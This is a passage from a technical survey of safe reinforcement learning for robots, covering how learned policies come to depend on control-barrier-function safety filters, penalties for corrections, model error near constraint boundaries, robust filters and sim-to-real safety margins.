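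They also found that policies trained with the off-policy algorithm SAC depended less on the filter than those trained with PPO. But in the detailed docking results for SAC, no setup succeeded in more than 6 percent of tests even with the filter, so removing it could not lower the success rate much.

### Penalizing corrections

A natural remedy is to make the policy pay for being corrected. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract

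w × |proposed action − executed action|²

from the reward at each step, where w is a weight. In the wall example, with w = 0.1, the penalty is 0 for a proposal of −1 m/s, 0.4 for −3 and 8.1 for −10. The three proposals still produce the same motion, but the reward now distinguishes between them.

In theory, any positive weight on the penalty for corrections should be enough to ensure that the best policy never triggers the filter, which isn't true of ordinary safety penalties. Whenever the filter corrects a proposal, the policy could have proposed the corrected action itself and produced the same motion without the penalty.

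The weight w doesn't matter for an ideal policy without noise, but exploration noise brings the trade-off back during training. Suppose the robot near the wall earns 1 unit of reward per meter per second of approach speed, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. At w = 0.1, the policy earns the most in a single step when its average proposal is about 1.6 m/s, well above the limit of 1 m/s. At w = 10, the best average is about 0.5 m/s, because the policy has to aim low enough that the noise rarely takes it over the limit.

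Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested several weights on a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. It had to fly a figure eight in five seconds, earning a reward of up to 1 at each of 250 steps for staying close to a moving reference point. They set the position limits 5 percent inside the figure eight, so following it exactly would violate the limits at its outer edges. Their filter predicts the drone's motion over the next 20 steps and looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps a safe trajectory available.

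Each version was trained five times and tested from 100 starting points. The table gives the total reward with and without the filter. The last column shows how abruptly the motor commands changed with the filter on.

| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter | Abruptness of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
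| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

At a weight of 0.1, removing the filter reduced the reward from 212.6 to 11.2, roughly what a drone would earn by staying about 1.2 meters from the reference point for the entire flight. The policy had apparently relied on the filter for much of the flying.

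At a weight of 10, the average reward was 210.7 both with and without the filter. But the standard deviation rose from 14 with the filter to 50 without it, so some flights must have gone considerably worse. All the policies in the table broke constraints when the filter was off, though less often at higher weights. A policy can therefore earn the same average reward without the filter and still depend on it for safety. Part of the reason may be that the penalty is squared, so a policy receives almost no penalty for actions that need only small corrections.

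The first three rows show the opposite mismatch. Policies trained without a filter earned less reward when tested with one, because they had learned to fly in ways that the filter prevented. This is a good reason to train with the filter that the robot will use. Filtered training was also much safer, with violations in about 0.2 percent of steps instead of 67 percent or more. Policies trained with the filter and safe starting points reached a reward of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training, but with the correction penalty added, each step took about five times as long to compute. The reduction in steps therefore matters most when experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot.

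Even a large penalty on corrections doesn't always prevent a policy from relying on the filter. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), a policy chooses both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. It earns a bonus for waiting longer and loses 100 units of reward for each step in which the filter takes over. When the bonus had a high weight, some policies trained with the DQN algorithm triggered the filter persistently, and their total reward fell. This looks like a failure of optimization, because a reward-maximizing policy would have avoided these interventions. Policies trained with the SAC algorithm on the same tasks never triggered the filter at any bonus weight.

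Haroon and colleagues also found that PPO did badly on their pendulum task, where it either chose the shortest waiting time or repeatedly triggered the filter. Hamilton and colleagues had found that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a filter. These results suggest that the choice of algorithm matters a lot, but they don't support a general preference for PPO or SAC.

### The filter and the penalty in CBF-RL

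In their work on CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the filter and the penalty by training four versions of a policy that steers a round robot past randomly placed obstacles to a goal. They tested the four versions in 1,000 random layouts.

A policy trained with the filter but no penalty for triggering it reached the goal in 98.8 percent of layouts with the filter on and 38.7 percent with it removed. The policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded in 51.4 percent. Training with the filter therefore made the policy worse at avoiding obstacles by itself than training without one. A likely reason is that the unfiltered policy lost some reward each time it hit an obstacle during training, while the filter prevented the other policy's collisions.

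Adding a penalty raised the success rates to 99.0 percent with the filter and 92.7 percent without. The penalty has two parts. In the notation used earlier for the filter, where the CBF condition is a·v ≥ b, the policy receives

min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the proposed velocity and v_safe is the filtered one. The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the condition, and the second how far the filter had to move it. In the navigation task σ is 0.5 and the researchers multiply the sum by 100.

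For the robot half a meter from the wall, a proposal of −1 m/s again incurs no penalty. A proposal of −3 m/s gives −2 for the first part and almost exactly −1 for the second, so the policy loses 300 units in one step. It can gain at most 20 in a step by approaching the goal. Even a proposal of −1.1 m/s, slightly too fast, incurs a penalty of about 14 units. The first part grows in proportion to the excess, so it doesn't nearly vanish for small violations the way a squared penalty does.

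Most of the improvement over the filter-only policy came from the penalty. A policy trained with the penalty but no filter succeeded in 91.9 percent of layouts, compared with 92.7 percent for the policy trained with both. With 1,000 tests each, a difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The gap was wider, at 87.6 and 91.7 percent, when the researchers trained the policies with random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter's main benefits were that it prevented violations during training and made training converge faster.

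The policy trained with both still failed in about 7 percent of layouts without the filter, compared with 1 percent with it. Yang and colleagues say such policies have internalized the safety constraint. A more cautious reading is that the penalty makes unsafe proposals rare, since training does not guarantee that the policy never makes them.

### A humanoid robot without its filter

Yang and colleagues removed the filter after training their policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid because a real humanoid's noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run reliably.

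In the first test, the operator sent velocity commands that would have made the robot walk into obstacles. The robot located the obstacles with a depth camera, and the software approximated each one as a cylinder. The robot changed its velocity and walked around them instead. The researchers plotted h, the estimated distance to the nearest obstacle, to show how much room it kept.

The second test was on stairs, where the robot risks hitting its toe against the next step. Here h was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the front of that step. The robot had no camera view of the stairs and sensed only its own joints and motion. It climbed stairs made from wooden pallets, with 14-centimeter steps, and two outdoor concrete staircases with steps of 14 and 15 centimeters. It also climbed 30-centimeter steps, where a policy trained without the CBF additions caught its feet and stumbled.

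These tests show that a policy trained with a safety filter can work on real hardware without it. They don't show how reliably, because the researchers report no success rates for the humanoid. The researchers also didn't compare it with a humanoid trained with the filter alone, the comparison that revealed the dependence on the filter in simulation. On the stairs, the new rewards included a revised foot-clearance term and a penalty on the force of the swinging foot. If the stumbling policy also lacked these, they may account for some of the difference.

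### Chattering

A policy that repeatedly triggers the safety filter can make the robot move badly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call it chattering when the controller repeatedly issues commands that would break a constraint, the filter repeatedly blocks them, and the robot oscillates.

The CBF filter in the wall example doesn't cause chattering if the policy pushes steadily, because the allowed speed declines smoothly. But a filter that switches to a backup controller can cause it. Suppose the policy drives toward the wall at 1 m/s, and the backup reverses at 1 m/s whenever the next step would bring the robot within 10 centimeters of the wall. At 50 steps per second, the robot could alternate between moving 2 centimeters forward and 2 centimeters back for as long as the policy keeps pushing. The robot never breaks the constraint, but it makes no progress and its velocity changes by 2 m/s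 at every step.

The last column of the table shows chattering, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure by dividing the change in commands from one step to the next by the length of a step, then combining the results into a single number. Filtered training with a correction weight of 10 reduced chattering from 16.4 to 3.8. A policy trained without a filter but with a violation penalty of 1 had nearly the same figure, 3.2. Chattering therefore seems to depend mostly on how strongly the reward discourages the policy from pushing against its limits, whether through filtered training or a penalty on violations.

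### Places where a filtered robot gets stuck

A CBF filter can also keep a robot from reaching its goal. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) consider controllers that would reach their goal from anywhere without a filter. With a filter, the robot may instead come to rest at an undesired equilibrium, loop forever, or move away without bound.

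For example, suppose a flat partition 4 meters wide stands between a robot and its goal, which is 4 meters directly behind the center of the partition's front face. The controller always drives straight toward the goal at a speed proportional to the distance. If the robot touches the face y meters to one side of the center, the controller proposes a velocity of 4 m/s forward and y m/s toward the center. The filter removes only the forward part, so the robot slides to the center. It stays there because the controller now proposes only forward motion, which the filter blocks. Control engineers call this equilibrium stable because the robot returns to it after a small push.

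A round pillar is less of a problem. A robot that approaches it exactly head-on also stops, but a robot slightly to one side slides around it. The stopping point is an unstable equilibrium, so a real robot is unlikely to stay there for long. Chen and colleagues point out that one unstable undesired equilibrium can be the best achievable result when the safe set has a hole in it, as it does around a pillar. Some starting positions lead around the left side and others around the right, and a controller that varies smoothly with position must have a dividing line between them.

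Stable traps, on the other hand, depend on the filter's design. The designer can change which allowed velocity counts as closest to the proposed one by weighting the directions differently. In the partition example, the weights could make the filter add 0.75 m/s to one side for every 1 m/s of forward speed it removes. At the face, the filter removes 4 m/s of forward speed and adds 3 m/s of sideways speed, enough to carry the robot past the edge from anywhere on the partition.

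Chen and colleagues adjust the controller, the weights and α together. They simulate many trajectories, measure how close each comes to the goal, and improve the settings while keeping the controller stable even without the filter. In their simulated obstacle courses, this removed stable undesired equilibria without giving up safety. The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network controlling a humanoid.

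Reinforcement learning with the filter switched on could have a similar effect. A robot stuck behind a partition stops earning reward for progress, so training favors policies that go around it. A policy trained without the filter may encounter this trap for the first time in use.

### A proof that filtered training loses no performance

A filter doesn't have to limit how good a policy can become, though some researchers have worried that it does. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for problems where the probability of ever failing must be exactly zero. They compare the best policy that meets this requirement with the best policy trained under a filter.

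The proof relies on what they call a perfect filter. Take the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if it keeps the robot in this set, and otherwise substitutes one that does. We can see why such a filter costs nothing by comparing the two kinds of policy:

1. A policy that never risks failure passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without. The best filtered policy is therefore at least as good as the best safe policy.
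2. Whatever a policy proposes, the actions that come out of the filter are safe. Policy and filter together therefore form a safe policy, which can't be better than the best one.

The best reward under the filter must equal the best reward a safe policy can achieve. So if training finds a policy within a small amount ε of that reward, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy's reward. Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind still converges when the filter is part of the environment.

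The result requires that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in the safe set, and that the rewards are bounded. The dynamics, the rewards and the filter can't change over time, and the robot has to use the same filter after training.

Because of the last condition, this proof is consistent with the evidence of dependence. Suppose −1 m/s is the best motion the filter allows for the robot near the wall. Then proposals of −1, −3 and −10 m/s are all optimal, and the theorem applies equally to each. The theorem does not cover what happens when someone removes the filter, and a policy can fully satisfy it while depending on the filter at every step.

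The CBF filter in the example isn't perfect in this sense either. A robot that can change its velocity instantly could safely approach the wall at 3 m/s and stop just in time, but the filter slows it down much earlier. Going from 50 to 5 centimeters away takes 0.15 seconds at 3 m/s and 1.15 seconds under the filter. If the reward depends on speed, the best filtered policy gets less reward than the best safe policy. A larger α reduces this difference.

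Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the Car robot on simplified Goal and Circle tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, using filters based on neural networks. One filter simulates what would happen if a learned fallback took over after each action, and allows the action only if the car could still stop safely. Over five training runs on each task, it allowed no violations. The final policies earned at least as much reward as those from standard SAC and Constrained Policy Optimization. A second filter, which relied on a network's estimate of whether each state was safe, allowed some violations.

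### Is dependence harmless if the filter stays on?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not consider a policy's dependence on the filter a problem as long as the robot uses the filter after training. They see their results as a reason never to remove it, even when training included a correction penalty. The optimality proof supports this view because it treats the policy and the filter as a single controller.

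But the filter can't always stay on, as the humanoid shows, and it can fail for a moment, for example when a sensor drops out. If the policy near the wall proposes −3 m/s when the filter fails, the robot hits the wall in a sixth of a second. At −1 m/s it takes half a second, and longer still if the policy slows down as the robot gets closer.

Changing the filter's settings can also cause trouble, even if the filter never fails. Suppose an engineer finds the robot too slow and doubles α from 2 to 4. At half a meter from the wall, the filter now allows 2 m/s instead of 1. A policy that proposes −1 m/s there continues as before, but one that proposes −3 m/s doubles its speed, because it had been relying on the old setting to slow it down. If it keeps pushing, it will be less than 1 centimeter from the wall after one second, instead of 7.

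A policy can be made less dependent on its filter with little loss of reward. In the quadrotor tests, raising the correction weight from 1 to 10 lowered the reward with the filter on by less than 2 percent, from 214.1 to 210.7, and raised the reward without it from 31.2 to 210.7. For a robot that will keep its filter, a correction penalty of this size seems a sensible precaution. To check whether the penalty has worked, the designer has to turn the filter off in simulation and count violations as well as successes, since the docking policies that succeeded 83 percent of the time broke a constraint in two steps out of three.

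## What happens near the boundary when the model is wrong

The shortest path around a disc touches it, and a policy that pushes against its filter approaches the wall as fast as the filter allows. Both are safe if the robot moves exactly as the equations predict and knows exactly where it is. On a real robot, wheels slip, position estimates drift and commands arrive late. A robot at the boundary has no safety margin to absorb any of this error. Reinforcement learning increases the risk because it tends to select actions whose danger the simulator underestimates.

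### How much margin an error requires

Suppose a robot plans to pass a forbidden zone with some margin, and its actual position differs from the plan by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The robot enters the zone when the error toward the zone exceeds the margin.

| Planned margin | Chance of a violation per pass | Chance of at least one in 100 independent passes |
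|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 1σ | 16% | nearly 100% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 90% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 13% |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.3% |

If σ is 1 centimeter, a margin of 4σ makes the 10.2-meter path around the disc only 1.6 centimeters longer. But training in a simulator without position errors doesn't reward the policy for taking even this slightly longer path.

Adding the errors to the simulator helps only if they match the real ones in size. Suppose the designer allows a violation in 2.3 percent of passes. The best policy in simulation then keeps a margin of two standard deviations of the simulated error, since any more would lengthen the path. If the real errors are twice as large, that margin is only one standard deviation of the real error, and the robot breaks the constraint in 16 percent of passes, about seven times the allowed rate.

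The last column of the table assumes an independent error on each pass. A miscalibrated sensor might instead shift the robot by the same amount every time. With a margin of 2σ, the chance of a shift large enough to cause a violation is still 2.3 percent, but a robot with such a shift enters the zone on every pass.

A robot that stays near a boundary is at risk at every step. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that if a filter satisfies a discrete-time CBF condition with probability at least 1 − p at each step, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − p)^H. At 50 steps per second and p = 0.001, this guarantee falls to 5 percent after one minute. A 99 percent guarantee for that minute requires p to be about 3 in a million. The robot may do much better than the guarantee, but they also point out that if random disturbances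 have no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, the robot will eventually leave the safe set whatever the controller does.

### A filter with the wrong model

A safety filter corrects the robot continually, so its errors don't simply add up. Under the CBF condition, a policy that pushes toward a forbidden zone as hard as the filter allows closes the gap at exactly dh/dt = −αh. Suppose the robot actually approaches faster than this by a constant δ, perhaps because the floor slopes. Then

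dh/dt = −αh − δ,

which has the solution

h(t) = (h(0) + δ/α)e^(−αt) − δ/α.

The exponential term decays to zero and h settles at −δ/α. With an error of 0.1 meters per second and α = 2 per second, the robot comes to rest 5 centimeters past the boundary, where the filter commands a retreat at 0.1 meters per second and the slope exactly cancels it. If the robot starts half a meter away, it crosses the boundary after about 1.2 seconds.

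A policy that itself targets a distance of 20 centimeters would correct for the slope much earlier. The filter's error does the most harm to a robot that relies on the filter to stop.

Random errors do less harm than constant ones of the same size. If the velocity error has a standard deviation of 0.1 meters per second and takes a new independent value 50 times a second, the errors partly cancel, and the robot's position near the boundary varies with a standard deviation of only 7 millimeters. This may help explain why, in Yang and colleagues' navigation task, policies trained with both the filter and the penalty reached the goal in 99.0 percent of layouts with the filter on, both with and without random velocity disturbances.

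Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the general version of the −δ/α result. They call a safe set input-to-state safe if, for disturbances up to a given size, the robot can't leave a slightly larger set once it starts there. For a CBF condition with a constant α, the larger set contains all states with

h(x) ≥ −δ/α,

where δ is the most by which the disturbance can lower dh/dt beyond what the condition allows. Their motivation was practical. In earlier work with CBFs, small sensing errors had led to breaches of narrow lane limits, and delays in sensing and actuation had led to collisions between flying robots. Engineers added a buffer, but had no theory to tell them how large it should be.

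A small disturbance can cause a large violation. In one of their examples, the state x must stay at or below 2 and changes at the rate −x + x²u, where u is the control. With u = 0 and no disturbance, x shrinks, so the system stays safe. If a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, x grows without limit from a starting value of 2, because the disturbance has more effect as x grows. With u = −x² and the same disturbance, x stays at or below 2.25. A designer therefore has to check that the controller limits the effect of the disturbance before relying on −δ/α.

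The bound that Yang and colleagues prove for filters that act in discrete steps has the same form. If each step lasts Δt, then after k steps

h ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(0) − μ/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error in h that a single step can cause because the filter treats a curved boundary as straight. Dividing μ by Δt gives an error per second, so the last term is again δ/α. For example, a robot sliding along the inside of a round arena with a radius of 2 meters, at 1 meter per second and 100 steps per second, gets 0.025 millimeters closer to the wall with each straight step. With α = 2, the bound allows it to end up about 1 millimeter past the boundary. At this step length, discretization matters far less than a velocity error of 0.1 meters per second.

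### Why a larger α is not a complete solution

Raising α reduces the overshoot δ/α. With α = 10, a velocity error of 0.1 meters per second puts the robot only 1 centimeter past the boundary. But a larger α also lets the robot approach the boundary faster, which makes delay a problem.

Suppose the filter uses positions that are 100 milliseconds old, and the robot starts at rest 10 centimeters from the boundary. With α = 10, the filter lets the robot move at 1 meter per second. For the first 100 milliseconds the filter still uses the starting position, so the robot reaches the boundary without slowing down. Over the next 100 milliseconds the filter uses the positions from the approach and allows an average of 0.5 meters per second, which takes the robot 5 centimeters past the boundary. With α = 2, the same delay causes no violation. A designer who raises α to compensate for a velocity error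 can therefore make the violation larger.

Many simulators hide this problem because they advance the physics only after the policy returns an action, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). An action therefore seems to take effect immediately, however long the network takes to compute it, while a real robot keeps moving during the computation. The textbook recommends measuring the full delay from sensor to motor on the robot and reproducing that delay and any variation in it in simulation.

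Delay can also make other errors worse. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) tested this in simulation with π0.5, a large pretrained policy for robot arms. It counted a safety violation if the robot moved an object other than its target by more than 2 centimeters or pressed on something it shouldn't with more than 150 newtons. The violation rates were:

| Camera position | No delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
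| As in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Moved by 60 degrees | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay alone added 3.5 percentage points and the camera shift alone added 17, but together they added 54. An engineer who tested each error separately would have badly underestimated the risk. The experiment did not compare policies with different margins, so it does not show how much a margin would have helped.

### Why training favors the simulator's errors

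A cost critic's errors make a policy look safer than it is, because training favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Training also favors actions that are safer in the simulator than on the real robot.

Suppose a robot has ten maneuvers for getting past an obstacle. Going faster earns more reward but reduces the robot's clearance. For each maneuver, the simulator's estimate of the clearance has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 centimeter. Training speeds up each maneuver until the simulated clearance is zero and then keeps the fastest one. If the maneuvers are otherwise alike, the fastest is the one whose clearance the simulator overestimates most.

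A maneuver chosen at random from the ten would have a 50 percent chance of entering the forbidden zone. The selected maneuver stays out only if the simulator has underestimated the clearance of all ten, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. On average, the selected maneuver takes the robot 1.5 centimeters into the zone. A simulated margin of 2 centimeters reduces the chance of a violation to 21 percent, still nine times the 2.3 percent for a maneuver chosen at random.

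Simulator errors that make a safe maneuver look dangerous mostly go unnoticed. The policy learns to avoid the maneuver, and the robot loses a little speed.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the corresponding effect on reward the simulation optimization bias. The best score a policy can get on a sample of simulators is, on average, at least as high as the best score any single policy could get across the full range of simulators. Training therefore overestimates real performance even if the simulators' errors average to zero.

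*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives a small example in which the same thing happens to a safety constraint. A robot chooses between two actions, each of which leads to a costly state with some probability. On the real robot, this probability is, say, 60 percent for action 1 and 55 percent for action 2, and the cost limit allows 55 percent. The simulated probabilities are off by at most 5 percentage points. Action 1 earns more reward and appears to satisfy the limit in simulation, so training always chooses it, although only action 2 is safe in reality.

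Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that powerful optimizers inevitably exploit small inaccuracies in a simulator, which they call "simulator exploitation". A training algorithm can do this without intent, just by comparing scores. They propose training the simulator against a policy that searches for its errors, instead of making it accurate on average. In continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that matter for the policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

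### The real Crazyflie flights

Most evidence on these effects comes from simulation, but some comes from tests on real robots. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, using policies trained with their filtered method. The filter's guarantee depends on a bound on model error, which is the difference between the state the filter predicts for the next step and the state the drone reaches. The largest error they found was 0.0205 in their simulation study and 0.1267 in the real flights.

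The second number is six times the first, but this doesn't mean reality was six times less predictable than the simulator, because the two setups use different models. The simulation model has 12 state variables and predicts 0.02 seconds ahead. The model for the real flights is a linear approximation with six variables and predicts 0.04 seconds ahead. Both numbers also combine errors in meters, meters per second and radians.

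Because the flight data contained many outliers, the researchers set the bound to 0.0515, the mean error plus three standard deviations, instead of using the maximum error. The largest measured error was about 2.5 times this bound, so the filter's guarantee did not cover all the errors they had already measured.

They also softened the constraints. The filter normally looks for a command that keeps the drone within its limits, and returns nothing if no such command exists. With soft constraints, it can choose a command that exceeds a limit, subject to a penalty, so it always returns one. The researchers report that this made the real experiments possible. It also means that the filter in those experiments discouraged violations without strictly ruling them out.

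The drone had to fly a figure eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum reward of 375. Each method had five flights. The last column gives the share of training steps that violated a constraint. Training took place in a simulator with randomized dynamics and added noise.

| Training | Reward in flight | Abruptness of commands | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
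| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Filtered training earned up to 20 percent more reward than training with neither a filter nor a violation penalty, but only about 1 percent more than training with the penalty. The filtered policies could fly the course, but the researchers did not report how often the drone crossed its limits in flight.

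The training violations are more informative. In the earlier simulation study, filtered training broke constraints in 0.2 percent of steps. Here, with noise, randomized dynamics and soft constraints, the share was between 2.7 and 11.9 percent. It was lower when the penalty for corrections was higher, as we would expect if a policy that pushes less against the filter leaves more room for errors. But the standard deviations are about as large as the averages, so the evidence for this trend is weak.

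### Violations and collisions on other robots

In other hardware tests, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) ran a learned filter on a delivery robot among pedestrians. During a successful run, the barrier value h, which is zero at the boundary, briefly fell slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to model mismatch and measurement noise. The robot hit no one because its barrier function reacts to an encounter well before the distance becomes small. With the same filter, a Crazyflie drone avoiding five moving obstacles also had slightly negative values but did not collide, while it did collide with each of two other filters.

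These small crossings look much like what input-to-state safety predicts. They were harmless because the boundary h = 0 was some distance from physical contact. If h had been the gap between the robot and the nearest pedestrian, a negative value would have meant a collision.

Larger model errors can cause collisions. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 had to avoid a drone while walking between waypoints. The filters' model assumed that the drone would fly straight at constant speed, but the drone turned toward the robot at random moments. When it turned into the robot's path, the robot collided with it under a filter that used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability but avoided it under the paper's new filter. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) also used a Go2, but the error was in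 the robot's estimate of its own position. The robot collided when it used a standard CBF filter and made it through the obstacles when it used the paper's filter.

These studies compare filters. A study by As and colleagues comes closer to comparing a policy that uses its whole allowance with a more cautious one. They trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, then tested them on the real machines without further training.

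The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its area. Its cost for being inside an obstacle was its kinetic energy, so the policy could not lower the cost by rushing through. The Go1 had to follow velocity commands, with a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint went beyond 75 percent of its limit. (This cost covers joint angles but not the loads on motors and gearboxes.)

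Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met their cost limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both real robots. Training with a more pessimistic cost kept policies within the limits on both. The comparison is small, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1, but it agrees with the theory that a policy that uses its whole cost allowance in simulation has no margin left for the difference between simulation and reality.

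### Robust filters

If a designer knows the largest possible velocity error δ, the fix is to ask for more from the start:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + δ.

A policy that pushes against this filter ends up exactly at the boundary if the error is as bad as possible. In the earlier example, with δ = 0.1 meters per second and α = 2, it stops 5 centimeters short if there is no error, and 10 centimeters short if the error is equally large but slows the robot down.

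Keeping 5 centimeters of clearance barely hinders the robot in open space, but clearance can hinder it much more in tight spaces. A robot 60 centimeters wide fits through an 80-centimeter doorway with 10 centimeters to spare on each side. If the designer raises δ to 0.25 meters per second to be safe, a robot pushing against the filter keeps 12.5 centimeters from each side when there is no error, so it can no longer get through.

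Errors in the position estimate are harder to handle, because the filter may be unable to determine which way to steer. Rober and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A point-based filter checks the CBF condition at the estimated position and adds a safety term. A set-based filter looks for a command that satisfies the condition at every position the robot might be in.

Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead and the robot may be slightly to the left or right of its estimated position. The safest way around is on the left in one case and on the right in the other. A set-based filter has to choose one command that is safe in both cases, so it may barely let the robot advance. A point-based filter uses only the estimate, which lets the robot move but can cause a collision if the estimate is wrong.

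Rober and colleagues combine the two in a filter that assumes the worst about the part of dh/dt that the robot can't control and uses the estimate for the part it can. A check afterwards can confirm that the chosen command is safe at every possible position, but it does not always succeed. They then train a network to replace the worst-case calculation. The network is less cautious and faster to compute, but has no formal guarantee.

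All these methods need a bound on the error, which is hard to choose when the data contains outliers, as in the Crazyflie study.

### Tighter limits, wider randomization and pessimistic costs

Designers who train with a cost limit can lower it in simulation. If the real limit is 25, for example, training with 15 leaves a reserve of 10. On the real car, As and colleagues tried this constraint tightening with training limits of 7.5 and 0. The tighter limits reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the real limit. Even in simulation, training had trouble meeting a limit of zero, as He and colleagues had also found in Safety Gym.

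A lower limit also applies equally in every situation. The simulator may be accurate when the car drives slowly in a straight line but inaccurate when it turns at speed. Lowering the limit restricts the car in both cases, so it earns less reward even where no extra caution is needed.

Widening the range of simulated conditions, known as domain randomization, didn't make the car safe either. In a test that used a more realistic simulator in place of the real car, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter in four steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policy exceeded the cost limit at every width. Every version of the training simulator left out the forces between tires and ground, so varying the throttle did not expose the policy to tire slip. Domain randomization also usually limits the average cost over all the simulated versions, so a policy can meet the limit on average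 while exceeding it in the versions that most resemble the real robot.

The pessimistic method, SPiDR, keeps the randomization but changes the cost. At each step, it asks several versions of the simulator to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. The training cost becomes

c + λv,

where c is the original cost, v is the variance of the predictions, added up over all state variables, and λ sets the degree of pessimism. If four versions predict a sideways speed of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 meters per second and agree on everything else, v is 0.0125. With λ = 45, a value that kept the real car within its limit, this adds about 0.56 to the cost of the step. When the versions agree, it adds nothing.

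The added term thus uses up part of the policy's allowance, so the original cost has to stay further below the limit, mainly in situations where the simulator is unreliable. As and colleagues prove that the real cost stays within the limit if the added term is at least as large as the effect of the worst model error. But disagreement between simulators is only an indirect measure of that error, because simulators that share a mistake can all agree on the wrong prediction. The analysis therefore also assumes that the real robot behaves much like the simulated ones.

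The pessimistic policies lost little performance in these tests. On the Go1, the pessimistic policy earned about as much reward as the one trained with ordinary randomization. On the car it earned more, because the other policy drove too fast and often overshot the goal. But the safety proof doesn't limit how much reward can be lost, and a robot may avoid safe areas merely because the simulators' predictions about them differ. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the value of λ that kept the policy within the safety limit under every tested condition also reduced its reward somewhat.

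To choose λ, As and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. This recovers reward but removes most of the margin that pessimism had created. The designer now sets the robot's distance from the limit using real measurements instead of simulated ones, but if the floor later gets slippery or the tires wear down, the robot again has little margin left.

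## Hardware loads that the training objective does not penalize

A larger margin protects a robot only in the quantities that its cost or constraint includes. In the Go1 tests by As and colleagues, for example, the cost depended on joint angles but not on motor temperature. Many training objectives have similar gaps. A policy can stay within every limit its designer specified and still overheat a motor or break a gear on the real robot, because most simulators don't simulate either failure.

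### What a walking reward contains

*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin et al., 2026) describes a typical reward for a four-legged robot. The robot earns reward for matching the commanded walking and turning speeds. It loses reward for bouncing, tilting, holding its body or feet at the wrong height, accelerating its joints sharply and changing its commands abruptly. No term depends on torque, foot impact or heat.

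*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) goes further by limiting the torque, speed and acceleration of every joint, as well as the force on each foot. The simulator has to calculate torque, speed and position at every step anyway, which makes them easier to limit than heat, impacts, battery state and wear.

Wan and colleagues had to add their own model of motor temperature because simulators for reinforcement learning lack one. Even with such a model, a training episode often lasts only 10 or 20 seconds, which is too short for motor temperatures to differ much between a hot gait and a cool one. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) calculate that an extra 10 watts of heating warms a motor of the four-legged Unitree Go2 by about half a degree in 20 seconds, and eventually by about 20 degrees if the heating continues.

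Impacts can be too short for a simulator to calculate their forces accurately. Chane-Sane and colleagues used simulation steps of 5 milliseconds. If a real foot stops within 1 millisecond of hitting the ground and its momentum changes by 0.5 newton-seconds, the average force is 500 newtons. A simulator that spreads the same change over one 5-millisecond step gives 100 newtons. The simulated robot may then move correctly even though the peak force on its gears is too low by a factor of five. In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) write that designers can build a maximum torque into the simulated robot, but can't do the same for the force between foot and ground.

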